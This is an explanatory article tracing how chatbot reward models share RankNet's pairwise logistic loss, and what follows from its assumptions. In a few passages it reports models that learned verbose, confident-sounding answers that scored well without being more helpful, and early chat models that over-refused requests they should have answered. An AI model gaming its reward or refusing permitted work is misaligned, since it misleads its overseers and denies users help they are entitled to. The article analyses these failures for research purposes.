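# Assumptions that language-model reward models inherited from pairwise web-search ranking

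## From ranking web pages to scoring a chatbot's answers

Pairwise ranking is a family of machine-learning methods that learn to order items from pairs in which one item counts as better than the other. Search engines of the 2000s used it to order web pages. A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to the quality of any answer a chatbot might write. It learns from pairs of answers, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score higher. The main training formula is nearly the same in both cases, and it rests on five assumptions: one number is enough to describe each item; preferences are transitive, so whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C; every pair has a winner; each comparison is a separate piece of evidence; and it makes no difference who did the comparing. These were sensible simplifications for the relevance of web pages, but it is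 less clear whether they suit a poem or advice about a quarrel with a friend.

### Two programs that put out scores

A search ranker takes a query and one document and outputs a score, which is a single real number. The search engine scores every candidate page this way and sorts the pages by score. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) describes a system built at Microsoft in which a simpler program first fetched up to 1,000 pages for each query and the ranker then put them in order. The ranker received 569 numbers for each page rather than the text itself. These numbers, many of them counts, came from the page's title, body, address and anchor text (the words of the links that point to the page), and they included some features unrelated to the query.

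A reward model takes in a user's prompt and one response from the assistant and, like a web-search ranker, outputs a single score. Nobody designs features for it. Developers usually start from a trained language model and add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into a single number, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They can then sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Or they can use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy (the language model being trained) gradually shifts, through trial and error, towards responses that score well.

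A reward model scores a response to a prompt, much as a search ranker scores a document for a query. Both fields get their examples from judges, people who grade or compare items, and both train on pairs, but for different reasons.

A search engine's user sees only the order of the pages. Earlier methods tried to assign each page to a rank, so they had to learn where on the number line one rank stopped and the next began. Burges and colleagues considered this unnecessary and trained only on which page in a pair should rank higher. Training on pairs did modestly better in their tests. They measured performance with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when pages with good grades are near the top. On held-out queries, their two-layer network scored 0.488 and a simpler linear version 0.477, against 0.460 for RankProp, a neural method that learns from single documents. The margins of error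 are about 0.01 each way, so the linear version's lead over RankProp is uncertain.

With reward models, the problem was that human ratings were unreliable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10. Good judges often used the scale differently, so one person's ratings were a stretched or shifted version of another's. When ratings bunched at values such as 7 and 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training because judges adjusted to the changing policy's output. The team switched to comparisons, which had proved almost as useful as ratings on synthetic tasks.

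### RankNet, step by step

Learning from pairs was already several years old when Burges and colleagues published RankNet in 2005. Ranking SVM grew out of a method that Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer published in 2000, which treats ranks as intervals on a line and computes its loss on pairs of examples. RankBoost, which Freund and colleagues published in 2003, combines many crude rankers into one, changing the weights of the training examples as it goes. RankNet also learns from pairs, but it uses a neural network and models the probability that one item ranks above the other.

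Take one query and two pages, A and B. The network scores each page separately, and the method then subtracts one score from the other:

$$d = s_A - s_B$$

The logistic function turns this difference into a probability that A should stand above B:

$$P = \frac{e^{d}}{1+e^{d}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 3 gives 0.95, and a deficit of 1 gives 0.27.

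The last ingredient is a target, $t$, for what the probability ought to be: 1 if A should stand above B, 0 if B should stand above A. RankNet measures the gap between probability and target with the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong probability:

$$C = -t\log P-(1-t)\log(1-P) = -t\,d+\log(1+e^{d})$$

With a target of 1, the loss is 0.05 when A scores 3 points higher than the other page, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 3.05 when A scores 3 points lower. As A's score falls further behind, the loss grows roughly linearly, which Burges and colleagues expected to be more robust to wrong labels than a squared penalty. The target can also be one half for a tie, where neither page is better. They tried this on artificial data, found that it made little difference, and used targets of 0 or 1 everywhere else.

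A ranker with only two features can illustrate one step of training. The features measure how well the query matches the body of the page and how well it matches the anchor text, and the score is their weighted sum. Page A has feature values of 1 and 2, page B has 2 and 1, and A is the better page. The weights start at 0.50 for the body and 0.20 for the anchor text, so A scores 0.90, B scores 1.20, and the ranker wrongly places B above A.

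The slope of the loss with respect to the difference $d$ is $P-t$, here 0.43 − 1 = −0.57. The slope for each weight is this value times the difference between the two pages on that feature, which is −1 for the body and +1 for the anchor text, so the slopes are +0.57 and −0.57. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope. With a step size of 0.5, the body weight falls by 0.29 and the anchor weight rises by 0.29.

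| | Body weight | Anchor weight | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | P(A above B) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.20 | −0.30 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| After the step | 0.21 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The pair is now in the right order. Real training takes much smaller steps (Burges and colleagues began with a step size of 0.001) and averages the effects of millions of pairs. In a neural network, the arithmetic involves more layers but follows the same procedure. The program runs the network once on each page, subtracts one set of slopes from the other, and multiplies the difference by the same common factor.

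The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. Pairs are used only during training. Afterwards the ranker scores one page at a time, a design Burges and colleagues chose for speed. Ranking 1,000 pages this way requires 1,000 scores, whereas comparing every pair would require 499,500 comparisons.

### Where the three and a half million pairs came from

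Microsoft's dataset held 17,004 queries from the American English market. For each query, judges had graded one or more pages on an absolute scale from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent one), rather than comparing pages in pairs. Burges and colleagues trained on two thirds of the queries (11,336), which had 384,314 documents, and formed 3,464,289 pairs from those documents.

Grading a few pages can produce many pairs. Suppose a query has ten graded pages: two with a 5, three with a 3, and five with a 1. Each 5 beats eight other pages and each 3 beats five, so ten judgments produce 31 pairs. The other 14 possible pairs drop out because both pages have the same grade and neither wins. The real training data averaged about 34 documents and 306 pairs per query.

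Some of the documents had no grade. The judges had originally graded pages to compare the top results of search engines, so a page marked "poor" was sometimes still quite relevant. To get clearer examples of bad matches, Burges and colleagues added a random 2% of the unlabeled training pages and treated them as having low relevance. If the training queries returned about 960 pages each, as the test queries did, that is a little over 200,000 pages, or roughly half of the training documents. A large share of the pairs therefore included at least one page whose low relevance was assumed. The assumption was reasonable, since a random page from far down a list of 1,000 results seldom answers the query.

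### The same loss under another name

Here is the usual loss for a reward model, for a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that the judge chose and a response $y_r$ that the judge rejected. The letter $r$ stands for the reward model's score and $\sigma$ for the logistic function:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

To compare it with RankNet's, set RankNet's target to 1 and simplify:

$$C = -d+\log(1+e^{d}) = \log(1+e^{-d}) = -\log\sigma(d)$$

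The two losses are identical when $d = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$. A reward model that scores the chosen response 0.90 and the rejected one 1.20 has the same loss as the toy ranker above, 0.85, and the same push on the difference, 0.57. This shared formula is called the pairwise logistic loss. RankNet's version is slightly more general because its target can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Writers on reward models normally reach the formula by another road, the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets

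$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths must be positive, but a neural network can output any number, so Lambert follows the common practice of writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, the logistic function of the score difference. The fitted scores are those that make the judges' actual choices most probable. The negative logarithm of that probability is the loss above.

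### Is "inherited" the right word?

The formulas are the same, but that alone does not show that one field borrowed from the other. The early papers record where their authors thought the method came from, and the reward-model papers do not name web search as a source.

The central reference for reward models is Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which predates today's chatbots. It dealt with simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and indicated which behaviour they preferred, and a neural network learned rewards that would explain those choices. The team credited three sources for the loss: the Bradley-Terry model, the Luce-Shepard choice rule from psychology, which extends that model to choices among any number of options, and the Elo ratings of chess players, which predict the winner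 of a game from the difference in the players' points. They credited earlier work on reinforcement learning from preferences, above all by Akrour and colleagues, for the overall approach, and Wilson and colleagues for the way of asking people. Their account of related work does not mention search ranking.

Two years later Ziegler and colleagues carried the method over to language models. They followed the 2017 work explicitly, with one change. A judge saw four texts and picked the best, because reading the prompt takes time and four options make better use of it. Their loss for a choice $b$ among four is

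$$-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) trains its reward model with the Luce-Shepard rule over four options, which reduces to the pairwise logistic loss when there are only two. The paper cites neither Bradley and Terry nor any work on search ranking. By then, apparently, citing "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was enough to justify the formula.

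*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the next step, when OpenAI's text summarization researchers went back from groups of four to pairs. Lambert's textbook associates the log-sigmoid form of the loss with InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, and the equivalent form $\log(1+e^{-d})$ with a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. He derives both from the Bradley-Terry model, but a later author's derivation is weak evidence of what either team had in mind.

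In web search, Burges and colleagues took the logistic function from earlier work on training neural networks to predict probabilities. They mentioned Bradley and Terry, but called the assumption that underlying strengths exist "overly restrictive for our needs." Their example was an ordinary ranking with no uncertainty, in which A certainly beats B, B certainly beats C, and A certainly beats C. In the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability 1 only if B's strength is zero. B's chance of beating C is then zero, or undefined if C's strength is also zero, so no set of strengths can reproduce this ranking.

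Burges and colleagues objected to the Bradley-Terry model only because it excludes certainty. They showed that, as long as scores are finite, RankNet's formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with $e^{\text{score}}$ as the strength, and they derived a consistency condition that their own target probabilities have to meet. But the preferences in their data were certain, since a page rated 5 always ranked above a page rated 3. RankNet used the logistic curve as a smooth way to push scores apart, and it could keep doing so for as long as training lasted.

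Christiano and colleagues used the same curve to describe how people choose. A person might choose either of two clips with nearly equal rewards, but will almost certainly choose the higher-reward clip when the gap is wide. People sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so the team adjusted the curve by assuming that one response in ten was random. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

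Chatbot reward models descend directly from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on games and robots, by way of Ziegler and colleagues. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT with the methods of InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. RankNet is not part of this direct line. Christiano and colleagues adopted Bradley and Terry's model of paired comparisons, while RankNet's paper cited it with a reservation. The similarity between the two approaches probably comes from shared goals, since anyone who wants a smooth loss on ordered pairs and a single score per item is likely to arrive at something like this formula. RankNet may still have had an indirect influence, because the preference-learning work that Christiano and colleagues built on had sources of its own.

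The assumptions are therefore "inherited" in a looser sense. They belong to the paired-comparison method, which search researchers had earlier applied to millions of pairs. Lambert and colleagues use the word just as broadly when they warn of "vestigial assumptions inherited from earlier technologies" in reward modelling. They mainly mean control theory and reinforcement learning, whose ideas go back through utility theory to Bentham and the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. They separate assumptions, which academics state and defend in some of the literature, from presumptions, which practitioners follow without stating them. They list the idea that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values as a presumption.

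### Grades turned into pairs, and pairs judged as pairs

The two fields differ most in how the winner of each pair is chosen, but the formula doesn't show this because its only inputs are a winner and a loser.

RankNet learned from derived pairs, in which the winner is the page with the higher of two separate grades. If three pages have the grades 5, 3 and 1, the first beats the other two and the second beats the third. A careless judge might put a page in the wrong place by giving it the wrong grade. But because grades are numbers, they cannot produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The grades had already ordered the pages before any pairs were derived, and the ranker's task was to recover that order.

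Reward models usually learn from direct comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses and chooses one. Given three short poems about autumn, one judge might prefer A to B for its rhythm. Another judge, or the same one on another day, might prefer B to C for its images, and someone else might prefer C to A because it is funny. These choices aren't derived from grades, so nothing in the procedure rules out such a cycle. Whether the judgments fit a single order depends on the judges and the poems, not on how the data was collected. The reward model will put the poems in a single order regardless, because it has only a score for each.

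Burges and colleagues had allowed for subjective judgments in their formulation, which accepts training pairs that contradict one another. They noted that assigning a preference is much more subjective than assigning a class. They suggested asking several people about each pair and using the share of votes as the target, although their search experiments never needed to account for such disagreement.

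Collecting pairs directly also takes more work than deriving them from grades. Grading one more page adds a whole set of new pairs to the data, whereas making one more comparison adds only one. Ziegler and colleagues trained their summarization models on 60,000 human choices, and their models for style on as few as 5,000. People in Christiano and colleagues' experiments typically took three to five seconds per comparison, but they were judging very short clips, and two long answers to a medical question take longer to read.

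Some reward models also learn from derived pairs, so the division between the fields is not clean. Lambert reports that the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset came from individually rated responses, with the highest-rated response to each prompt matched to a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In mathematics, developers often pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, which amounts to a scale with two grades. InstructGPT falls between direct and derived pairs. According to Lambert and colleagues, its judges scored each response in a group and then ranked the whole group. The pairs taken from such a ranking are direct, since the judge saw all the responses, but a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. The pairs also overlap heavily, so the InstructGPT team fed those from each prompt to the model in one batch.

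Some of the five assumptions are built into the model itself, so changing the data cannot remove them. Others come from the loss, or from what dataset builders record and leave out.

| Assumption | Where it enters | How it enters |
|---|---|---|
| One score per item | Model | The network puts out a single real number for each document or response |
| Transitive preferences | Model; with derived pairs, also the data | Scores lie on one line, and so do grades |
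| No ties | Data and loss | Developers leave out pairs without a winner, and the target is always 0 or 1 |
| Independent comparisons | Loss | The total loss is a plain sum or average over pairs, as if no two of them were connected |
| Interchangeable judges | Data and model | A training example holds the two items and the winner without the judge's identity, and the score does not depend on who is judging |

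## One number for each answer

RankNet was fast because it gave each page a single score, so ranking n pages took only n runs of the ranker. Burges and colleagues thought that a ranker that took in two pages at a time would be "prohibitively slow" for many applications. A good sorting procedure could avoid comparing every pair and order 1,000 pages with roughly 9,000 comparisons, as long as the comparisons never contradicted one another. But that is still about nine times as many runs as scoring each page once, and the user has to wait for them to finish.

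### The probability ranking principle

Scoring each page alone and then sorting is fast, and the theoretical case that it also produces a good list is the probability ranking principle, which Robertson (1977) examined in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* ("IR" is information retrieval, the study of search). The principle states that a system serves its user best by listing documents in order of how likely each one is to be relevant, provided it estimates those likelihoods as well as the available data allow. In *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a chapter of his 1979 textbook, van Rijsbergen notes that Robertson credited the idea to W. S. Cooper, although Maron had already claimed in 1964 that such a ranking was optimal.

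Sorting pages by their probability of relevance works because moving a less likely page above a more likely one never increases the expected number of relevant pages the user reads, wherever the user stops. For example, if three pages have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the user reads only two, the sorted list gives the user 1.5 relevant pages on average. Swapping the second and third pages lowers that to 1.2.

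The argument assumes that one page's relevance doesn't depend on the others, which Robertson saw as the principle's major problem. Van Rijsbergen quotes Goffman's objection that one document can raise or lower the value of the information in the next. For example, a second copy of a page has the same probability of relevance as the first but is useless to anyone who has read the first. Search companies deal with this outside the score for a single page. Google (2025) has its raters report duplicate results separately, and the overview of Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023) asks for a diverse set of results, where diversity is a property of the whole list rather than of any page in it.

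*When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?*, a 1992 paper, adds two more conditions. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70% of pages given a probability of 0.7 are relevant, and there must be no uncertainty about them. The number could also measure either how likely a page is to be relevant or how relevant it is. For example, one page may be sure to help a little, while another has an even chance of being excellent or useless. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, found that ranking by probability of relevance and ranking by degree of relevance are different principles. They judged neither adequate alone and concluded that no single principle could replace both.

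The limit that matters most for a reward model is that people with different needs can type the same query. In *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) considered the probability ranking principle safe for one user with one need, and noted that the counterexamples depend on a population of users. Suppose 60 of every 100 people who type "jaguar" want the car and 40 want the animal. Every good page about the car then has a 0.6 probability of being relevant and every good page about the animal has 0.4, so the sorted list starts with only car pages, even though a mixed list would give all 100 people something relevant.

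A chatbot usually sends one answer, so duplicate results aren't a problem, but it can serve the other 40 people only by writing a longer answer that covers both meanings.

### Relevance was already a mixture

Web relevance has always covered more than topic, because a page can be on topic and still come from somebody who knows nothing about it. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) tell raters to represent the user and include a part on page quality. Raters assess both page quality and "Needs Met", which is about how well a result serves the person searching. According to Search Engine Land, which reported on a talk about the guidelines, they judge quality by the expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness of a page's main content and its creator.

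Google asks its raters for separate judgments of each page, even though the user sees a single order. It uses these ratings to evaluate its ranking systems, and they do not directly affect rankings (Google, 2023). RankNet's training data, by contrast, held only one grade for each page.

Robertson and Zaragoza defend a yes-or-no notion of relevance, in which a document is relevant if the user would like the system to point to it. Mixing different qualities in one judgment was tolerable because this is a modest standard that many of them can help a document meet. They concede that documents might be relevant "in different ways, not just to different degrees."

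### What a single score can and cannot express

A reward model scores a response to a particular prompt, so the qualities that earn a high score can change with the prompt. It can rank the possible responses to any one prompt in any order. The score doesn't have to be a sum of separate qualities, so it could drop sharply at the first factual error, even if the rest of the response is charming.

The trouble starts when one prompt calls for two different orders. Suppose response A is accurate but cold, and response B is warm but less accurate:

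| | Accuracy | Warmth | Total with weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth | Total with weights of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

A has the higher total whenever accuracy carries more than two thirds of the weight. Accuracy clearly deserves that much weight when the prompt asks for the maximum daily dose of a medicine. A single score can rank A first for that prompt and B first for a prompt about a dog that died this morning.

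Lambert gives an example that is harder to settle, in which a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer answer acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run and some rest. Some people in that state want the first answer and others want the second, so no single score for either answer is right for both groups, and the prompt does not show which group the user belongs to.

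Training on pairs settles such cases by counting wins. Suppose accuracy has the larger weight in 60 of 100 cases with the same prompt, and the judge always chooses the response with the higher total. The pairwise logistic loss is lowest when A's predicted chance of winning is 0.6, which puts A's score 0.41 above B's. A policy that learns from this score will move towards answers like A for everybody. But on the totals in the table, always sending A averages 0.59 and always sending B averages 0.69, because A wins by 0.12 and loses by 0.42. The training pairs omit these margins and record only which response won.

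A second limit applies even when a judge's preferences are orderly. Burges and colleagues proved that, under the logistic formula, the probabilities for neighbouring items in a list determine the probabilities for all other pairs. With ten responses, nine probabilities determine all 45. Suppose a judge picks A and B equally often because one is more accurate and the other is warmer. Someone then tidies one clumsy sentence in A, and the judge prefers the tidied version to the original 95% of the time. The formula requires the tidied version to beat B 95% of the time as well, but one smoother sentence would hardly settle a choice between accuracy and warmth. To predict this judge's choices, a model needs information about how the responses differ, which the gap between two scores doesn't contain.

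If one response is at least as good as the other on every quality and better on at least one, it gets the higher score under any positive weights.

### Length, tone and safety

How much information a single score loses depends on how often real responses are better in one way but worse in another. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. The first, from an early language model, is a single sentence with three tips. The second has headings, numbered steps, a rule of thumb and a suggestion to see a clinician if the problem persists. It is longer, better organised and more informative, but a judge's preference for it doesn't record which of these differences led to the choice.

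Judges are often instructed to merge several qualities into one verdict. Lambert reproduces the instructions for the LLM judge in MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The judge should consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and must then choose A, B or a tie. The instructions give no weights for these factors. The judge is also supposed to ignore length, which is difficult to do while rewarding depth and detail.

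Length can also affect a score when no judge cares about it. In the earlier two-feature example, training raised the weight of the feature that the better page had more of, and length can gain weight the same way. Suppose judges prefer careful answers, which tend to be longer, so the chosen response is 100 words longer in 70 pairs out of 100 and 100 words shorter in the other 30. The chosen response is then 40 words longer on average, and the first training steps raise the weight on length. Later steps can undo this if the model learns features that predict the choices better. But length is much easier to compute than factual accuracy, so the model may never learn such features.

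Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected challenges of training on human feedback. He describes models that learned to write verbose, confident-sounding responses, which scored well without being more helpful. His account shows that practitioners are familiar with the problem, but it doesn't establish how much of a typical score comes from length.

The evidence on safety is mixed. An early and popular use of human feedback was to make models both helpful and harmless, and Lambert counts it as a success across varied datasets, so one score can evidently serve two aims. But he also lists over-refusal, where a model turns down requests it should answer, among the common signs of trouble in early chat models. A merged score could cause this. Suppose a flat refusal rates 1.0 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, and a careful answer rates 0.9 for both. The refusal wins if harmlessness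 carries more than 90% of the weight, and with a single score nobody sets that weight or can read it off afterwards. However, Lambert regards it as an open question which training errors lead to such failings, so over-refusal may have another cause.

### Separate scores with explicit weights

The most direct alternative is a multi-attribute reward model, which puts out several numbers for each response, say one for accuracy, one for warmth and one for safety. Judges grade or compare responses on each quality separately, and each output learns from its own labels. The developer then chooses the weights and adds up the results:

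$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k$ is the score for quality $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, which may depend on the prompt. The result $R$ is again a single number that depends only on the prompt and the response. In principle an ordinary reward model could have learned the same function, so the separate scores add nothing for ranking purposes. They are useful because anyone can see why a response scored well, and if answers get too long, a developer can lower one weight instead of collecting new comparisons. If the product has information about the user that isn't in the prompt, the weights can depend on that too, which solves the problem in the table above.

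Scoring accuracy and warmth separately takes more judging, since every response needs several labels. Adding the scores together also imposes a restriction that a single score does not have. Take a third response, C, with an accuracy of 0.7 and a warmth of 0.55. It is warmer than A and more accurate than B, but no choice of weights gives it the highest total. A developer who wants at least 0.7 for accuracy and at least 0.5 for warmth would pick C and reject A and B. Minimum requirements like these are often closer to what people mean by "safe and helpful" than a weighted sum is.

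### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the fixed list of qualities with a checklist written for one prompt. Lambert dates the rise of rubrics in training to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend the methods that work for mathematics to questions without a checkable answer. One of his examples is a prompt for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five of the rubric's ten items are hard rules, including that there be exactly five artifacts and that each come from a different culture and period. The other five are principles such as clarity and consistent formatting.

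In the usual procedure, a language model reads the prompt, sometimes with a reference answer, and writes the items and their weights. The policy then produces several responses. An LLM judge checks each response against the items, and the policy shifts towards the responses that did best.

Lambert prints one set of instructions for science questions in which a rubric has 7 to 20 items. Essential, important and optional items carry weights from 1 to 5, and common pitfalls carry −1 or −2. For a physics question, a rubric might give 5 points for stating that total mechanical energy stays the same, 3 for working through the numbers and 1 for an example such as a pendulum, and take off 2 for failing to mention that friction is negligible. A response that says total mechanical energy stays the same and describes the pendulum, but leaves out the numbers and friction, gets 5 + 1 − 2 = 4 of a possible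 9 points.

Lambert considers the gains from this kind of training established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality. Writing a rubric for every prompt costs money, so developers often begin with a general one for the whole field. Rubrics are also partly subjective. One of the hard rules for the museum prompt is that the response should convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery", which an LLM judge has to assess much as it would decide which of two poems is better. A rubric makes the weights visible, but it can't be used to determine which of two users wrote an ambiguous prompt.

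### Comparing two answers without scoring either

The other alternative judges pairs of responses without scoring each one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that a model predicting the winner of a pair could depend on the two responses in any way, and that subtracting one score from the other is just a special case. They trace this case to the goal of maximising reward, which presupposes that all responses can be ranked in a single order. They argue that in general one should train a model of pairs, which could even represent preferences that run in a cycle.

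A pairwise generative reward model reads both responses together and writes its verdict as text. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) built one at ByteDance, described in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. Its input contains the prompt, a new response and a reference response, called the anchor, followed by a question about which is better. The model answers "yes" or "no", and the probability it gives to each word serves as its judgment. Language models often favour whichever response comes first, so the team trained on both orders of every pair and added a small penalty for inconsistent answers.

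The model compares the new response with the anchor in both orders, and the reward is the average probability that the new response is better. If the model gives the new response a 0.8 chance of being better in one order and 0.6 in the other, the reward is 0.7. A response identical to the anchor always gets 0.5.

Xu and colleagues trained this model on 261,760 human comparisons and tested it against an ordinary single-score model. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with each kind of reward.

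| Test | Pairwise | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices, familiar kinds of data | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Agreement with human choices, unfamiliar kinds of prompt | 74.4% | 70.9% |
| Trained policy, overall score on internal tests | 52.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained policy, instruction following (IFEval) | 86.7 | 84.3 |
| Trained policy, graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 55.1 | 52.1 |
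| Trained policy, coding (LiveCodeBench) | 45.9 | 47.4 |

The gains are modest, and coding got worse on the public test. Part of the improvement in judging comes from running the pairwise model twice, once with the responses in each order. On unfamiliar prompts, it was right 74.4% of the time in one order and 70.5% in the other, which is slightly below the single-score model. The results also come from one company and mostly use its own data.

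The experiment still gives each response a single number. The anchor stays fixed for each prompt, so the reward depends only on the prompt and the new response. This reward places every response on one scale, from sure to lose against the anchor to sure to win.

Xu and colleagues still used a single-score model to choose the anchors. They sampled several answers from the starting model and kept the one with the highest score. In tests with a smaller policy, the overall result rose from 39.2 with one sample to 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. They explain the drop by saying that the single-score model's highest scores become unreliable when there are many candidates.

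Using an anchor reduces the number of runs a pairwise model takes. With 16 responses, comparing each one with the anchor in both orders takes 32 runs, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240. A single-score model would judge the same responses in 16 runs.

### Something still has to choose

A defender of single scores can reply that all these methods end by combining the qualities anyway. A chatbot must send one answer, and reinforcement learning needs one quantity to increase. Any rule that ranks the candidate responses to a prompt from best to worst can be written as a score by giving the worst response a 1, the next a 2, and so on.

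This reply is correct, and it narrows the complaint to when an answer's qualities are combined and who can inspect how it is done. In web search, the user did the final weighing, looking down the list and skipping a trustworthy but dull page for a livelier one. With an ordinary reward model, the judges weigh the qualities before training starts, and the pairs record only the outcome. Separate scores and rubrics let developers do the weighing later, so one who makes both a medical reference tool and a companion for lonely people can use the same labels with different weights.

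The method of combining scores also matters. Suppose a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning, gives the steps of one solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and gives all three steps of another 0.65. The first solution has the higher average (0.70 against 0.65), but the second has the higher minimum (0.65 against 0.3). Lambert lists averages, minimums and sums that give more weight to later steps as possible methods. The minimum makes more sense for a proof, since one false step invalidates it. A reward model with a single output also combines the strengths and weaknesses of an answer in some way, but its developer cannot look up the method.

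### Single scores in 2026

Single-score reward models remain the standard tool for learning from preferences. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that developers do most preference tuning with Bradley-Terry models like those described here. Many well-known projects have modified the loss, but no modification has become accepted best practice. He also reports that generative reward models tend to score lower than existing ones on tests built for reward models. Xu and colleagues found that the two kinds performed about equally on RewardBench, one such test, and that their pairwise model did better only on other data.

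Lambert relies mainly on published research, and he warns that the practices of large companies are more opaque. The share of training that depends on these models has clearly shrunk. In early 2023, much of the interest in improving language models after their initial training was in learning from human feedback, which is now one stage among several. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use rewards from automatic checks, where a single number is much easier to defend because the answer is either right or wrong.

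## Using a ranking score as a reward to maximise

A search engine uses scores to put existing pages in order. The user sees the same list whether three pages score 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. Training changes a policy to raise its average score, so the size of each score matters too. The policy also writes new responses, including kinds that no judge compared.

### Adding 5 to every score

As with RankNet, adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so the offset, the part of the score that all responses to a prompt share, can't be determined from the data. A reward model might centre its scores around −20 for recipes and around 3 for poems, and fit the judges' choices as well as a model that centres both around the same score.

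Developers seldom let a policy chase the score freely. They subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt $x$, training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability for the reference policy. The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta$ sets its price. The best policy has a closed form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

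$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

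Adding 5 to every score multiplies each numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{5/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves more generally that reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. The paper's method uses this result to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

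Training uses small samples in practice, so the offset can do harm when a batch mixes several prompts. A simple training method makes responses that score above a baseline more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 6 and 8, and two responses to another score 1 and 3. If the baseline is the overall average of 4.5, the method makes both responses to the first prompt more likely and both responses to the second less likely, including the better one. The changes caused by the offset cancel out over many samples, because the probabilities for each prompt must add up to 1, but they add noise in a small batch. If the baseline is instead each prompt's own average, the method makes the responses that scored 8 and 3 more likely and those that scored 6 and 1 less likely.

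Dividing by the batch's standard deviation does more lasting damage. The four scores have a standard deviation of 2.7, mostly because their offsets differ, while the standard deviation within each prompt is 1. Dividing by 2.7 shrinks the gap between a better and a worse response from 2 points to 0.74, which has the same effect as making the KL penalty 2.7 times as large.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained policies at NVIDIA with REINFORCE and PPO. REINFORCE sampled four responses to each prompt and compared each score with the average of the other three, so any offset shared by the four scores cancelled. PPO used a second network to estimate the expected score. On Arena Hard, a chatbot test with an LLM judge, the starting model scored 55.7, the PPO policy 58.6 and the REINFORCE policy 85.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that errors in the second network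 held PPO back, though they did not isolate that cause.

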